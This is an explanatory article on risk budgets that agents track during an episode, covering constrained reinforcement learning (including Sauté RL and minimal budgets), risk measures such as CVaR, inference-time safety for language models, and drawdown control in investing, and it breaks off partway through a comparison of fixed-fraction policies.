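# Risk budgets that AI agents carry through an episode

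## What it means for an agent to carry a risk budget

An agent carries a risk budget when it tracks how much more risk or damage it may incur before breaking a limit, and takes that amount into account when choosing what to do next. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model that operates software tools. The idea draws on safe reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety limits), control theory, finance and, most recently, work with language-model agents.

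Suppose an agent has ten jobs to do, one after another. It can do each job safely and earn 1 point, or do it fast and earn 2 points with a 10% chance of causing one unit of damage. Accidents on different jobs are independent. The agent's owner wants points but has set a limit of one unit of damage. The agent has its first accident while working fast on the third job, and must now decide how to do the remaining seven.

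That depends partly on memory. An agent with no record of the accident has to act at job four as it would after three clean jobs. It also depends on how the owner worded the limit. If no run may exceed one unit, the agent has used up its allowance. If the limit is one unit on average over many runs, the plan may already allow for an occasional bad run, in which case the agent need not change anything. If the owner asked for a low chance of having any accident at all, the failure has already happened, and the limit no longer constrains the last seven jobs.

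### Decision processes and the remaining budget

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is what the agent knows about its situation when it decides (here, which job it has reached). An *action* is a choice open to it (safe or fast). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end (ten jobs). The *reward* is the points earned at each step, and the *safety cost* is a non-negative number assigned to each step (1 for an accident and 0 otherwise).

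A *Markov decision process* combines these with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit on safety cost, and the task is to find the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) counted seven common ways of writing that limit, and complained that researchers had put far more effort into new algorithms than into working out how the seven relate.

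If the total budget is d, the remaining budget B starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

B(0) = d, and B(t+1) = B(t) − c(t)

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this update with damage of either 0 or 1, so the balance either stays the same or drops by one. When later costs count for less than earlier ones, Wachi and colleagues also divide the balance by the discount factor after each subtraction. Both versions rely on costs never being negative. The balance in the simple version then never rises, and the total for the episode stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds the balance left at that moment. The agent can therefore check the limit on the whole episode one step at a time.

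The remaining budget can affect the agent's behaviour only if it is part of the state. Adding it to the state is called *state augmentation*, and *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses this method. With a budget of one unit, the ten-job agent now distinguishes twenty situations within its limit instead of ten, because it can face each job with the unit either available or already used.

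Castellano and colleagues use a simple example to show that an agent under a hard limit needs to remember its remaining budget. The agent has two moves. Going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best plan is to go left until the budget is used up and then go right. A policy that depends only on the original state cannot count its moves to the left, so the only such policy that is sure to respect the limit goes right at once and earns the least. They also show that the agent does not have to store its whole history, because a policy that uses the state and the remaining budget can match the best policy with a full record of the past. For limits on average damage, it has long been known that policies without any such memory can do as well as policies with it.

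### How to word the limit

C is the total safety cost of an episode, E is an average over many runs, and P is a probability. α is a confidence level, such as 95%, and δ is a tolerated chance of failure.

| Limit | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation constraint | E(C) ≤ d | Single runs far above d, if enough other runs fall below it |
| Chance constraint | P(failure at any step of the episode) ≤ δ | Failure in a share δ of runs, however bad each failure is |
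| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Any damage up to d, and none beyond it except on a set of runs with probability zero |
| Limit on value-at-risk | VaR(C) ≤ d, where VaR(C) is the smallest z with P(C ≤ z) ≥ α | Losses of any size in the worst 1 − α of runs |
| Limit on conditional value-at-risk | CVaR(C) ≤ d, where CVaR(C) is the minimum over ν of ν + E(max(C − ν, 0)) / (1 − α) | Some runs above d, if the worst 1 − α of runs average no more than d |

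Suppose the agent does all ten jobs fast. It causes one unit of damage on average and has at least one accident in about 65% of runs. Its value-at-risk at the 95% level is 3 units, because 93% of runs have two accidents or fewer and nearly 99% have three or fewer. Its conditional value-at-risk, the average damage over the worst 5% of runs, is about 3.3 units.

That last figure needs care when damage comes in whole units. Three or more accidents occur in 7% of runs, so the average over those runs, about 3.2, covers more than the worst 5%. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) gave a definition that subtracts the excess, and the formula in the table agrees with it. The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), who proved it in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* for losses that vary continuously. It is useful in practice because a value of ν that minimizes it is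 the value-at-risk, so one calculation gives both measures.

Value-at-risk and chance constraints are closely related. A 95% value-at-risk of at most 2 means that at most 5% of runs have more than two units of damage. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) note in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that engineers often call value-at-risk constraints chance constraints. Under either name, they have the weakness that Acerbi and Tasche point out, which is that value-at-risk gives the *smallest* loss among the worst cases, when most people would want to know the expected loss in those cases.

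Another objection to value-at-risk is that the figure for a group can exceed the sum of the figures for its members. Suppose each of two agents has a 4% chance of causing ten units of damage, independently of the other. At the 95% level, each has a value-at-risk of zero. Together they have nearly an 8% chance of at least one such loss, and a value-at-risk of ten. An owner who checked the agents one by one would miss this risk. Conditional value-at-risk avoids the problem because the figure for the whole is never more than the sum of the figures for the parts. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, in the version effective from January 2022, reflects a similar shift among bank regulators to expected shortfall, another name for conditional value-at-risk.

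Expectation and chance constraints are easier to confuse, because both allow some bad runs. Suppose one process does one unit of damage on every run, and another does ten units on one run in ten. Both average one unit, so an expectation constraint treats them the same. Under a chance constraint, the result depends on what counts as failure. If any damage counts, the second process does better because it fails less often. If only damage above one unit counts, the first does better because it never fails. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on the average imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two limits are not equivalent.

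The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is the expected number of failures. Holding the expected number to 0.05 therefore holds the chance of any failure to at most 5%. This bound can be far above the true chance. For the agent that does every job fast, the chances at each step add up to 100%, but the true chance of at least one failure is 65%. Many researchers accept this gap because, as Wachi and colleagues report, a limit on the probability of failure over a whole episode is very hard to handle directly.

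### Damage done and probability accepted

The update rule for B does not specify what c(t) measures. It can be either the damage that has happened or the probability of failure that the agent accepted when it acted, regardless of the outcome.

An account kept in damage changes with outcomes, and so partly with luck, while an account kept in probability changes with the agent's choices. If the agent does five jobs fast and has no accidents, the damage account still shows the full budget, but the probability account, which deducts 0.1 for each fast job, has fallen by 0.5. If the first fast job instead ends in an accident, the damage account falls by a whole unit and the probability account falls by 0.1, as it would have without the accident.

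*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction in a problem with a row of slot machines, some of which are unsafe because they do harm more often than a set tolerance allows. A damage signal records whether a given pull did harm. A separate count, called exposure, goes up by one whenever the agent pulls an unsafe machine, whether or not that pull does harm. Exposure is a count of bad choices rather than a sum of probabilities, but luck doesn't change how it is counted either.

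Robot planners often express the budget as a probability from the start. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) limits the chance of a collision by time T to at most ρ + δT. The fixed term ρ suits a single task with an end, while the growing term δT suits a machine that runs indefinitely, for which a designer might allow a certain chance of collision per million steps. A planner can also divide a probability budget unevenly. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives the example of a racing driver who goes close to the wall at a corner, where this shortens the path, but not on the straight, where it would gain nothing.

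A damage account needs a reliable way to detect harm after the fact, and a probability account needs an estimate of the chance of harm before each action. Either may be hard to get. A damage account is also poorly suited to rare disasters. If an agent repeatedly takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying a database, its balance will probably stay full for hundreds of steps and drop only after the database is destroyed. A probability account would reflect the risk much sooner.

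Some recent systems for language-model agents use a charge that is strictly neither. The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores each step for how risky it looks, using both rules about the tool, its inputs and any secrets they contain, and a language model that reads the context. It subtracts the scores from one budget shared by the whole workflow. Before a step goes ahead, it samples possible outcomes and checks whether the bad tail of the next charge fits within the remaining budget. The arithmetic is the same B(t+1) = B(t) − c(t), but each charge is a judgment about risk, and its meaning depends on the scorer.

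### Risk attitudes, tokens and money

A risk *attitude* is how much an agent dislikes gambles. Economists and planners usually represent it by a curve that gives each outcome's value to the agent. A risk budget is an amount the agent can use up. The two can vary separately. With the same budget, a cautious agent may do all ten jobs safely even though it could do a few of them fast, while a bold agent may work fast until the budget is used up.

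A risk budget and an attitude to risk can also work together. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), on planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, describes a "dynamic" attitude that depends on how much of a resource remains. The agent is indifferent to risk while it has plenty and becomes averse to it below a threshold. This fits the definition at the start, because the remaining balance affects behaviour. But the balance works by changing the agent's attitude to risk, and attitude alone does not rule out any action if the reward is large enough.

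Budgets of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), time or money also differ from risk budgets. *BAGEN* (2026) examines whether language-model agents can estimate, partway through a task, how much of their token or money budget remains, and warn when they are unlikely to finish within it. These skills are useful, but they concern what the work costs whoever pays for it, not how risky it is. A token budget and a risk budget can even conflict, since an extra check before a dangerous action uses tokens but reduces risk.

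*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that look after computer networks and IT systems, lists budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and risk. In its formulas, the first three are running totals, but the risk budget is a ceiling on the probability that the current action breaks a rule, and this probability is not added up across actions. Thirty independent actions, each with a 1% chance of breaking a rule, would all pass a 1% ceiling, but together they have a 26% chance of at least one violation. Such a ceiling is a sensible safeguard, but it is not a risk budget in the sense used here, because earlier actions do not reduce the risk allowed for later ones.

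### Where the views divide

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about how to state the limit and who should track the budget. Some want a limit that holds on every run, with the remaining balance stored in the agent's own state. Fund managers who practise drawdown control limit how far an account may fall from its highest value, and scale their risk to the margin that remains. Much of safe reinforcement learning limits safety cost only on average, while many robot planners budget the probability of failure. In a fifth view, Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, wants a trusted layer of software beneath the agents to track the budget instead, charging each action for the loss it could leave behind and refusing any action that would exceed the balance. The five views differ most on whether an agent that can see its balance takes worse risks because of it, whether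 the agent or anyone else can understate the charges, and when to refill a depleted budget.

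## The case for a limit that holds on every run

Some losses are so bad that no number of later good runs can make up for them, and a good average over many runs does little for the people harmed in one. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be good enough. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) give the example of a car, which needs enough fuel at every point of the journey, not just on average.

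Averages can also hide a wide spread. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can keep to its budget on average and still occasionally take an unsafe action. Castellano and colleagues simulated the spread in their two-move example, where each move to the left earns one point. If the limit is an average of five units of damage, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. About a third of its runs then do more than five units of damage, and 13% do more than ten. If the limit of five must hold on every run, the best policy goes left five times and stops. Both policies earn five points on average, so the stricter limit does not reduce the average reward in this example.

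The policy that stops after five moves has to count them. McMahan and Zhu prove that, under a hard limit, a policy that doesn't track how much of its budget it has used can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Such a policy must either avoid nearly all risk or take a chance of breaking the limit. They also prove that policies designed for limits that hold only on average, or with a given probability, can exceed a hard limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and that lowering the budget to compensate can lose almost all the reward.

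### The ten jobs under a hard limit

Suppose no run of the ten jobs may do more than one unit of damage. An agent that cannot remember its accidents can do at most one job fast, because any two fast jobs might both go wrong. It can expect to earn at most 11 points.

An agent that can see its balance should work fast until its first accident and safely after that. Working backwards from the last job shows that this policy is best. With no budget left, the agent has to do every remaining job safely, so k jobs earn k points. With the unit still available, the policy earns an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9^k) extra points over k jobs. Going fast now adds one point but carries a 10% chance of losing the extra points on later jobs. Those extra points always total less than ten, so the expected loss is less than one point (0.61 at the first job, where it is largest), and going fast is worthwhile at every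 job.

The agent does 6.51 jobs fast on average. The table compares its results with those of three simpler policies.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected damage | Chance of two or more accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs safe | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One job fast, the rest safe | 11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fast until the first accident, then safe | 16.51 | 0.65 | 0 |
| All jobs fast | 20 | 1 | 26% |

A policy of doing every job fast would satisfy a limit of one unit on average. It earns about 3.5 points more than the best policy under the hard limit, but it breaks the hard limit in a quarter of runs.

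### How Sauté reinforcement learning works

A problem with ten jobs is easy to solve by hand, but the problem of controlling a robot with dozens of sensor readings is not. Sauté reinforcement learning converts a problem with a hard limit into an ordinary one that existing learning algorithms can handle.

Because safety costs are never negative, a limit on the final total is the same as a limit on the running total at every step. The agent can check this limit using the remaining budget B, which is part of its state. The problem is still a Markov decision process with B included, since the new value of B depends only on its old value and the latest cost.

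In their own Sauté experiments, Sootla and colleagues divided every safety cost by the budget d, so the balance started at 1 whatever the budget. They did not discount the costs; discounting would have partly refilled the balance at each step.

The main change is to the reward, so that an overdraft ruins the run. If r is the original reward, the new one is:

r′(s, B, a) = r(s, a) if B ≥ 0, and −∞ if B < 0

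A policy with any chance of an overdraft now has an expected reward of minus infinity. The limit has become part of the reward instead of a separate constraint.

Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite numbers, so Sauté replaces −∞ with −n, where the designer chooses n. All these changes fit in a layer of code around the simulated environment and leave the learning algorithm almost untouched. Sootla and colleagues applied them to five existing algorithms.

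### What the theorems prove

Sootla and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for problems without randomness, a policy is best for the original problem exactly when it is best for the version with an infinite penalty.

Theorem 2 allows for randomness and uses a finite penalty n. Under mild conditions, such as bounded rewards, the best policy can depend only on the state and the balance, and standard algorithms can find it by computing the value of each situation from the values of those that may follow. As n grows, the best achievable value converges to the best value under an infinite penalty. By a third theorem, if the problem with an infinite penalty has a best policy whose expected reward is not minus infinity, that policy keeps the hard limit with probability one, and no other policy that keeps the limit has a higher expected reward.

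Theorem 2 is about values, so it leaves open what the policy does at any particular n. With a finite penalty, the best policy may still accept a small chance of an overdraft if the reward is high enough. Suppose the ten-job agent reaches its last job with an empty balance, and an overdraft carries a single penalty of n points. Going fast gains one point and carries a 10% chance of the penalty, so it raises the expected score whenever n is below 10. If the chance of an accident were one in a million, it would do so for any n below a million. A designer who does not know how small the chances are therefore cannot be sure that n is large enough. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings even a large n may be a poor stand-in for infinity.

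A very large n also makes learning harder. Sootla and colleagues tried several values on a task where the agent balances a double pendulum and earns between 0 and 1 per step. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. At 10,000 and 100,000 the number rose again, which they attributed to numerical problems in training. The average score was highest at n = 1,000.

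### What the experiments found

On a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, Sootla and colleagues combined Sauté with three learning algorithms, trained each version five times and tested each trained policy on 100 runs. None of these runs went over budget, but some runs did with methods that limit the average cost. Staying within budget on 500 runs per algorithm is good evidence that the failure rate is low, but it doesn't prove the rate is zero. A policy that failed in 0.5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of staying within budget on all 500.

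The paper also reports figures collected during training on two other tasks. In one, a robot arm had to avoid an unsafe region. In the other, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal past a hazard.

| Method | Arm, budget 10: average cost | Arm: 99th percentile | Wheeled robot, budget 20: average cost | Wheeled robot: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
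| Sauté | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Constrained policy optimization (limits the average) | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| Adjustable price on safety cost (limits the average) | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Limit on conditional value-at-risk | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |

With the wheeled robot, both methods that limit average safety cost kept it below 20, but at least a tenth of their runs had a safety cost of 52 or more. Sauté avoided nearly all of this cost and earned slightly less reward, 2.77 against 2.90 to 2.96 for the other constrained methods. The robot arm comparison is less informative because the methods that adjust a penalty on safety cost never settled on a stable policy there.

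Sauté did not always stay within its hard limit. On a version of the goal task with a car-like robot, its average cost during training was 0.22 and the 99th percentile was zero. So at most 1% of runs had any cost, and those runs must have averaged about 22 units, which is over the budget of 20. The policy was still changing during those runs, but Sootla and colleagues also report that finished policies exceeded the budget a few times on the wheeled-robot task.

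Another test supports the claim that the agent needs to see its balance. When Sootla and colleagues removed the balance from the state in the double-pendulum task, the agent left part of its budget unused and scored much worse. Removing it did little harm in the simpler pendulum task, because every run began from nearly the same position, so the balance at any given moment varied little between runs.

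Because the budget is the starting value of a state variable, one policy can serve several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those amounts, although a few runs went over the limit. When Sootla and colleagues instead drew the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 during training, the policy kept to the limits more reliably. The ten-job example suggests why this works. An agent that starts with two units and has one accident is in the same position as an agent that started with one unit and has had none, so the policy for a large budget contains the policies for smaller ones.

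### The smallest budget that makes a task safe

A designer also needs to know how small a budget can be before nobody can guarantee it. Castellano and colleagues define the *minimal budget* k*(s, a) as the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of staying within the limit, provided that it acts as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies:

k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

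D is 1 if damage can occur on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The maximum represents the worst luck, and the minimum the most careful behaviour. k* is found by setting it to zero everywhere and reapplying the formula until the values stop changing. Some values may grow without end, in which case no finite budget is enough.

In the ten-job example, k* is 0 for a safe job and 1 for a fast one. A policy stays within the limit if and only if it never takes an action whose k* is higher than the current balance. The agent can therefore first rule out any action with a higher k*, then look for reward among the rest.

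The formula depends on which events are possible and not on how likely they are, so the agent can learn k* without estimating any probabilities accurately. It only has to see every possible event at least once. Castellano and colleagues show that the following number of tries, for each action in each state, is enough:

N ≥ (1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, μ is the probability of the rarest possible event, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With a δ of 5%, the ten-job agent needs to try each action about 92 times at each job. If the rarest accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the agent would need about 9,200 tries.

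Some of the agent's tries during training will do damage. Castellano and colleagues, who study slot machines, accept that an algorithm with no prior knowledge can learn that a machine is harmful only by pulling its lever. If no harm at all is acceptable, the algorithm discards a machine the first time it does damage. Finding a machine that does harm with probability μ takes 1/μ pulls on average. The guarantee of safety with probability one therefore applies to the trained policy, not to training. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in Sauté.

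### When no policy can comply

Because k* ignores likelihood, a tiny chance of harm counts as much as a large one. Suppose a job done safely still has a one in a thousand chance of an accident. An agent that does all ten jobs safely then has about a one in 22,000 chance of two accidents. That chance is enough to violate a hard limit of one unit, and no policy can comply because none is safer.

A bigger budget does not solve the problem. In the worst case all ten jobs go wrong, so the minimal budget for the task is now ten units. But with ten units the agent may do every job fast, because ten jobs can never cause more than ten accidents. Every hard limit is therefore either impossible to guarantee or too loose to make the agent work more carefully.

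Sauté with an infinite penalty has the same difficulty. If every policy has some chance of an overdraft, every policy has an expected reward of minus infinity, so a careful policy scores no better than a reckless one. A finite penalty would still favour the careful policy, but without the guarantee. Sootla and colleagues were aware of the problem. The simulator they used for the wheeled robots normally places hazards at random, and they fixed the hazards in place to avoid "unsolvable problems". Their results on those tasks therefore show little about how well Sauté works in an unpredictable environment.

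A hard limit can become impossible to meet as soon as harm has any chance of recurring. An average limit can become impossible too, though this takes more randomness. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, tested an agent on a grid where it did not always move as intended. When its moves became unreliable enough, no policy could keep even the average cost within budget.

One solution is to treat very rare events as impossible. Engineers often have to do this, and it gives the agent a limit it can meet. But the limit is then guaranteed only with high probability, and how high depends on which events the designer chose to ignore.

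### Finding the best policy

Even when a hard limit is achievable, the best policy may be hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu study *anytime constraints*, which require the running total to stay within budget at every step with probability one. They also allow negative costs, such as refuelling a car. With negative costs, a limit at every step is stricter than a limit on the final total, because a driver who runs out of fuel halfway can't reach a filling station further on.

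Finding the best policy under a hard limit is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a traveller chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. If each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the safety cost, the best policy gives the best way to pack the bag. With two or more separate budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

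The problem is hard when the agent might have to distinguish many different running totals. The number of possible totals can double with every step if costs are arbitrary fractions, but it stays manageable if they are small whole numbers. The ten-job agent's problem is easy because it has only two balances to consider.

For harder cases, McMahan and Zhu round the running totals down to a coarser scale. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the true limit, but may exceed that limit by a small amount ε. To prevent this, the designer can run the same method with a budget of B − ε, where B is the true budget. The policy then stays within the true limit, but its reward is only guaranteed to match that of the best policy under the smaller budget.

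That can be much lower, because under a hard limit a small change in the budget can cause a large change in reward. If the owner of the ten-job agent lowered the limit from 1 unit to 0.99, the agent could not risk a single accident, and its expected reward would fall from 16.51 points to 10. These jumps may also cause trouble for dynamic programming, the step-by-step method of calculating values that most reinforcement learning relies on. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that Sauté's hard limit can be a problem for this method.

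The worst case did not appear in McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack-like problems. Even in the trials where the two policies differed most, the one that might overspend earned rewards close to those of the one that could not. The approximate method solved 100-step problems in two seconds when it could exceed the budget by up to 10%, while the exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem.

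### Later methods and language models

Some recent work keeps the running balance but gives up the hard limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider an agent that works indefinitely and has to meet a limit on its long-run average. Like Sauté, their algorithm records the accumulated violation in the state, but it replaces the infinite penalty with one that grows with the violation up to a fixed maximum. Because the penalty is capped, they can prove how fast the algorithm learns. With high probability, the total violation after T steps grows no faster than roughly the square root of T. The average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep rising, so a run a hundred times as long might have ten times the total violation. Their result suggests that a running balance is useful even to designers who do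 not want a hard limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also use a balance to rule out actions, but their method learns from recorded data instead of by trial and error. It estimates the lowest expected further cost after each action and removes the action if that cost exceeds the balance. If nothing is random, this keeps the total cost within budget. With randomness, tracking the exact balance does not guarantee that even the average total stays within budget, because bad luck can leave the agent with a balance below the expected cost of its safest option. For those cases, they track a different figure that adjusts for the agent's luck so far. As with Sauté, one trained policy works for any starting budget.

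*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a check that runs while the agent is working. It uses the remaining budget, the time left and the context to set a ceiling on how much of the budget the next action may use, and changes any proposed action that would exceed it. If the ceiling is never higher than the remaining budget, and the true amount each action will use is known in advance, the total stays within budget on every run.

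*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies Sauté to the text a language model produces, without retraining the model. Each token is an action, and the state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, generates several continuations at a time, scores them and keeps the best. A small trained network predicts whether each one will finish within budget and how good the answer will be. Continuations predicted to exceed the budget receive a large penalty.

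Ji and colleagues prove a result like the third Sauté theorem. If the infinite-penalty problem has a best policy with a finite cost, that policy is safe with probability 1. They then tested InferenceGuard with a budget of 10 on a standard set of safety prompts. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, every response stayed within budget. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, 91.04% did, so about one response in eleven exceeded a limit that in theory should almost surely hold.

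These failures probably occur because InferenceGuard only approximates the policy in the theorem. It uses a finite penalty and a trained predictor, and it can choose only among the continuations that the model produces, even if none of them is safe. Ji and colleagues note that even a perfect rule for choosing would not determine how many samples they need, and they make the samples more varied when none is safe. Randomness in the environment cannot explain the failures, because the next state in text generation is just the old text plus the chosen token.

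Ji and colleagues took the safety costs from another trained model that rates how harmful a text is, so the 100% figure for Beaver means only that no response went over budget by that model's ratings. If the model fails to recognise a harmful answer, the answer counts as safe.

Every hard limit depends on its cost function in this way. Suppose the ten-job agent has a detector that misses one accident in five. The agent works fast until the detector reports an accident, so its recorded damage never exceeds one unit. But in about 5% of runs it has two or more real accidents, because it keeps working fast after one that the detector missed.

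## The case for scaling risk to the remaining margin, as in drawdown control

Under a hard limit, the best policy for the ten jobs is to take full risk until the first accident and none after it. Fund managers who practise drawdown control instead reduce risk gradually as the account nears its limit, so that a run of losses brings it ever closer to the limit without taking it across.

Fund managers have a commercial reason to control drawdowns. Cherny and Obłój (2013) note in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model* that many clients withdraw their money after a large fall. One deep loss can therefore ruin a fund whose average results are good.

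### Drawdown, floor and cushion

V(k) is the value of an account at step k, and V_max(k), the *running maximum*, is its highest value so far. The *drawdown* is the fall from that peak, here as a fraction of it:

d(k) = (V_max(k) − V(k)) / V_max(k)

A limit d_max on the drawdown sets a *floor* at (1 − d_max) × V_max(k). The *cushion* is the amount by which the account exceeds its floor:

C(k) = V(k) − (1 − d_max) × V_max(k)

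Suppose an account is worth 95, its peak was 100 and the drawdown limit is 10%. The drawdown is 5%, the floor is 90 and the cushion is 5. If the account climbs to 110, the floor rises to 99 and stays there even if the account then falls, which protects part of the gain.

The cushion resembles the remaining budget B, except that it can grow again. When the account is at its peak, the cushion grows slowly because each gain also raises the floor. At a peak of 100, a gain of 1 raises the floor by 0.9 and the cushion by only 0.1, while a loss of 1 reduces the cushion by 1.

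### Investing in proportion to the cushion

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out the best policy for an investor who can trade continuously and never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of peak wealth. They assumed constant relative risk aversion, which means the investor's dislike of a gamble over, say, 5% of their wealth does not depend on how rich they are. The best amount to hold in risky assets is then proportional to the cushion, which is the gap between current wealth and the lowest level the investor will accept.

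An older strategy, constant-proportion portfolio insurance, follows the same rule with a floor that doesn't depend on the account's peak. The difference matters at an all-time high, where Grossman and Zhou show that a floor tied to the peak grows faster on average than the account, so the investor can expect to reduce the risky holding. Close to the floor, the investor can expect to increase it.

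Cherny and Obłój extended the result to a much wider class of markets, and to floors that depend on the peak in more complicated ways. They start with an account V that has no drawdown limit and construct from it an account X that has one. At every moment, X earns the percentage return of V, but only on its cushion:

change in X = (cushion of X) × (percentage return on V)

As the cushion shrinks, so do the changes in X, and X never reaches its floor. Each account that respects the limit corresponds to exactly one unrestricted account, so the investor can solve the unrestricted problem with a changed utility function (the value assigned to each level of wealth) and convert the answer back to the restricted account. If the floor is a fraction α of the peak and the investor's risk aversion is ρ, the risk aversion in the unrestricted problem is α + ρ(1 − α).

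With a floor at 90% of the peak, a fairly cautious investor with a risk aversion of 3 should invest the cushion as someone with a risk aversion of 1.2 would invest their whole wealth. The investor takes more risk with the cushion, but the cushion is at most a tenth of the account. In the standard model, where the share in risky assets is inversely proportional to risk aversion, the investor's total exposure at the peak is a quarter of what it would be without the limit.

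The two problems have the same best long-run growth, but an unrestricted investor with a risk aversion of 1.2 can suffer a drawdown of any size, because risk aversion alone does not cap drawdowns.

Cherny and Obłój's *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints* (2013) shows that a floor that does not follow the peak usually does not reduce long-run growth. The investor can secure the floor with part of the money and invest the rest freely, and starting with a smaller sum does not change the growth rate. Long-run growth therefore does not reflect the effect of investing less at the start. Ten jobs are too few for an agent to rely on such effects fading, so it needs a result for a fixed number of decisions.

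### Which actions are safe

Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, considers an investor who makes N separate decisions and knows the range of possible returns at each step, but not necessarily their probabilities. An investment keeps the account within its drawdown limit for every possible return if and only if its worst-case loss, including trading costs, is no more than the cushion C(k).

The proof considers where the account might end up after the step. If it ends above its old peak, the drawdown is zero and the limit holds. If it does not, the peak and the floor have stayed where they were, and the limit holds exactly when the new value is at least the old floor. Any value above the old peak is also above the old floor, so one test covers both cases:

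V(k) − loss ≥ (1 − d_max) × V_max(k), which is the same as loss ≤ C(k)

The test must hold for every possible return, so an investor only needs to check the worst one. Applying the test at every step keeps the investor within the limit on every run.

If the worst possible return is −20%, an investment of E can lose at most 0.2 × E. The account worth 95 has a cushion of 5, so E may be at most 25. The worst return would then take the account exactly to its floor of 90, whereas an investment of 26 could take it to 89.8.

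An investor who always invests the maximum can therefore lose the whole cushion in one step. If the investor puts in half the maximum, 12.5, the worst return loses 2.5 and leaves a cushion of 2.5. The next investment is then 6.25. Each further worst return halves the cushion, so it never reaches zero. Hsieh's theorem gives the largest safe investment, and investing less than that makes the approach to the floor gradual.

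### Finding the best safe action

Hsieh next shows that every safe investment u(k) has the form

u(k) = C(k) × γ(k)

where γ(k) is an investment that can lose at most 1. If the investor only buys, γ in the example can be anything from 0 to 5. The set of permitted γ depends on the assets and the trading costs, but not on the state of the account. A designer can work out this set once and let the cushion determine the scale. Hsieh assumes that every investment could lose money under some possible return, since otherwise nothing would limit its size.

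To choose the best γ, Hsieh maximizes expected final wealth and assumes that returns at different steps are independent. An account of 95 with a peak of 100 is in the same position as one of 950 with a peak of 1,000. The investor therefore needs to track only the ratio z = V/V_max, which with a 10% limit lies between 0.9 and 1. At the end, J_N(z) = z. For earlier steps, a Bellman recursion (a formula that works backwards from the last decision, as in the ten-job example) gives:

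J_k(z) = max over γ of E[ w′ × J_{k+1}(v′ / w′) ]

v′ = z + (z − (1 − d_max)) × (net gain on γ), and w′ = max(1, v′)

Here v′ is the next account value and w′ the next peak, both as multiples of the current peak. Multiplying J_k(z) by the current peak gives the highest expected final wealth that any safe policy can achieve. The ratio z has the same role as the balance in Sauté reinforcement learning.

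At the last step, the resulting policy puts the whole cushion at risk if any investment has a positive expected gain, because expected wealth rises in proportion to the amount invested. Scaling to the cushion keeps the investor within the limit, but it doesn't make the policy especially cautious, because how much of the cushion to risk depends on the investor's objective.

### Comparison with a fixed fraction

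A simpler policy invests the same fraction of the account at every step. To be sure of respecting the limit over N steps, Hsieh shows, its worst-case loss per step must be at most this fraction of the account:

1 − (1 − d_max)^(1/N)

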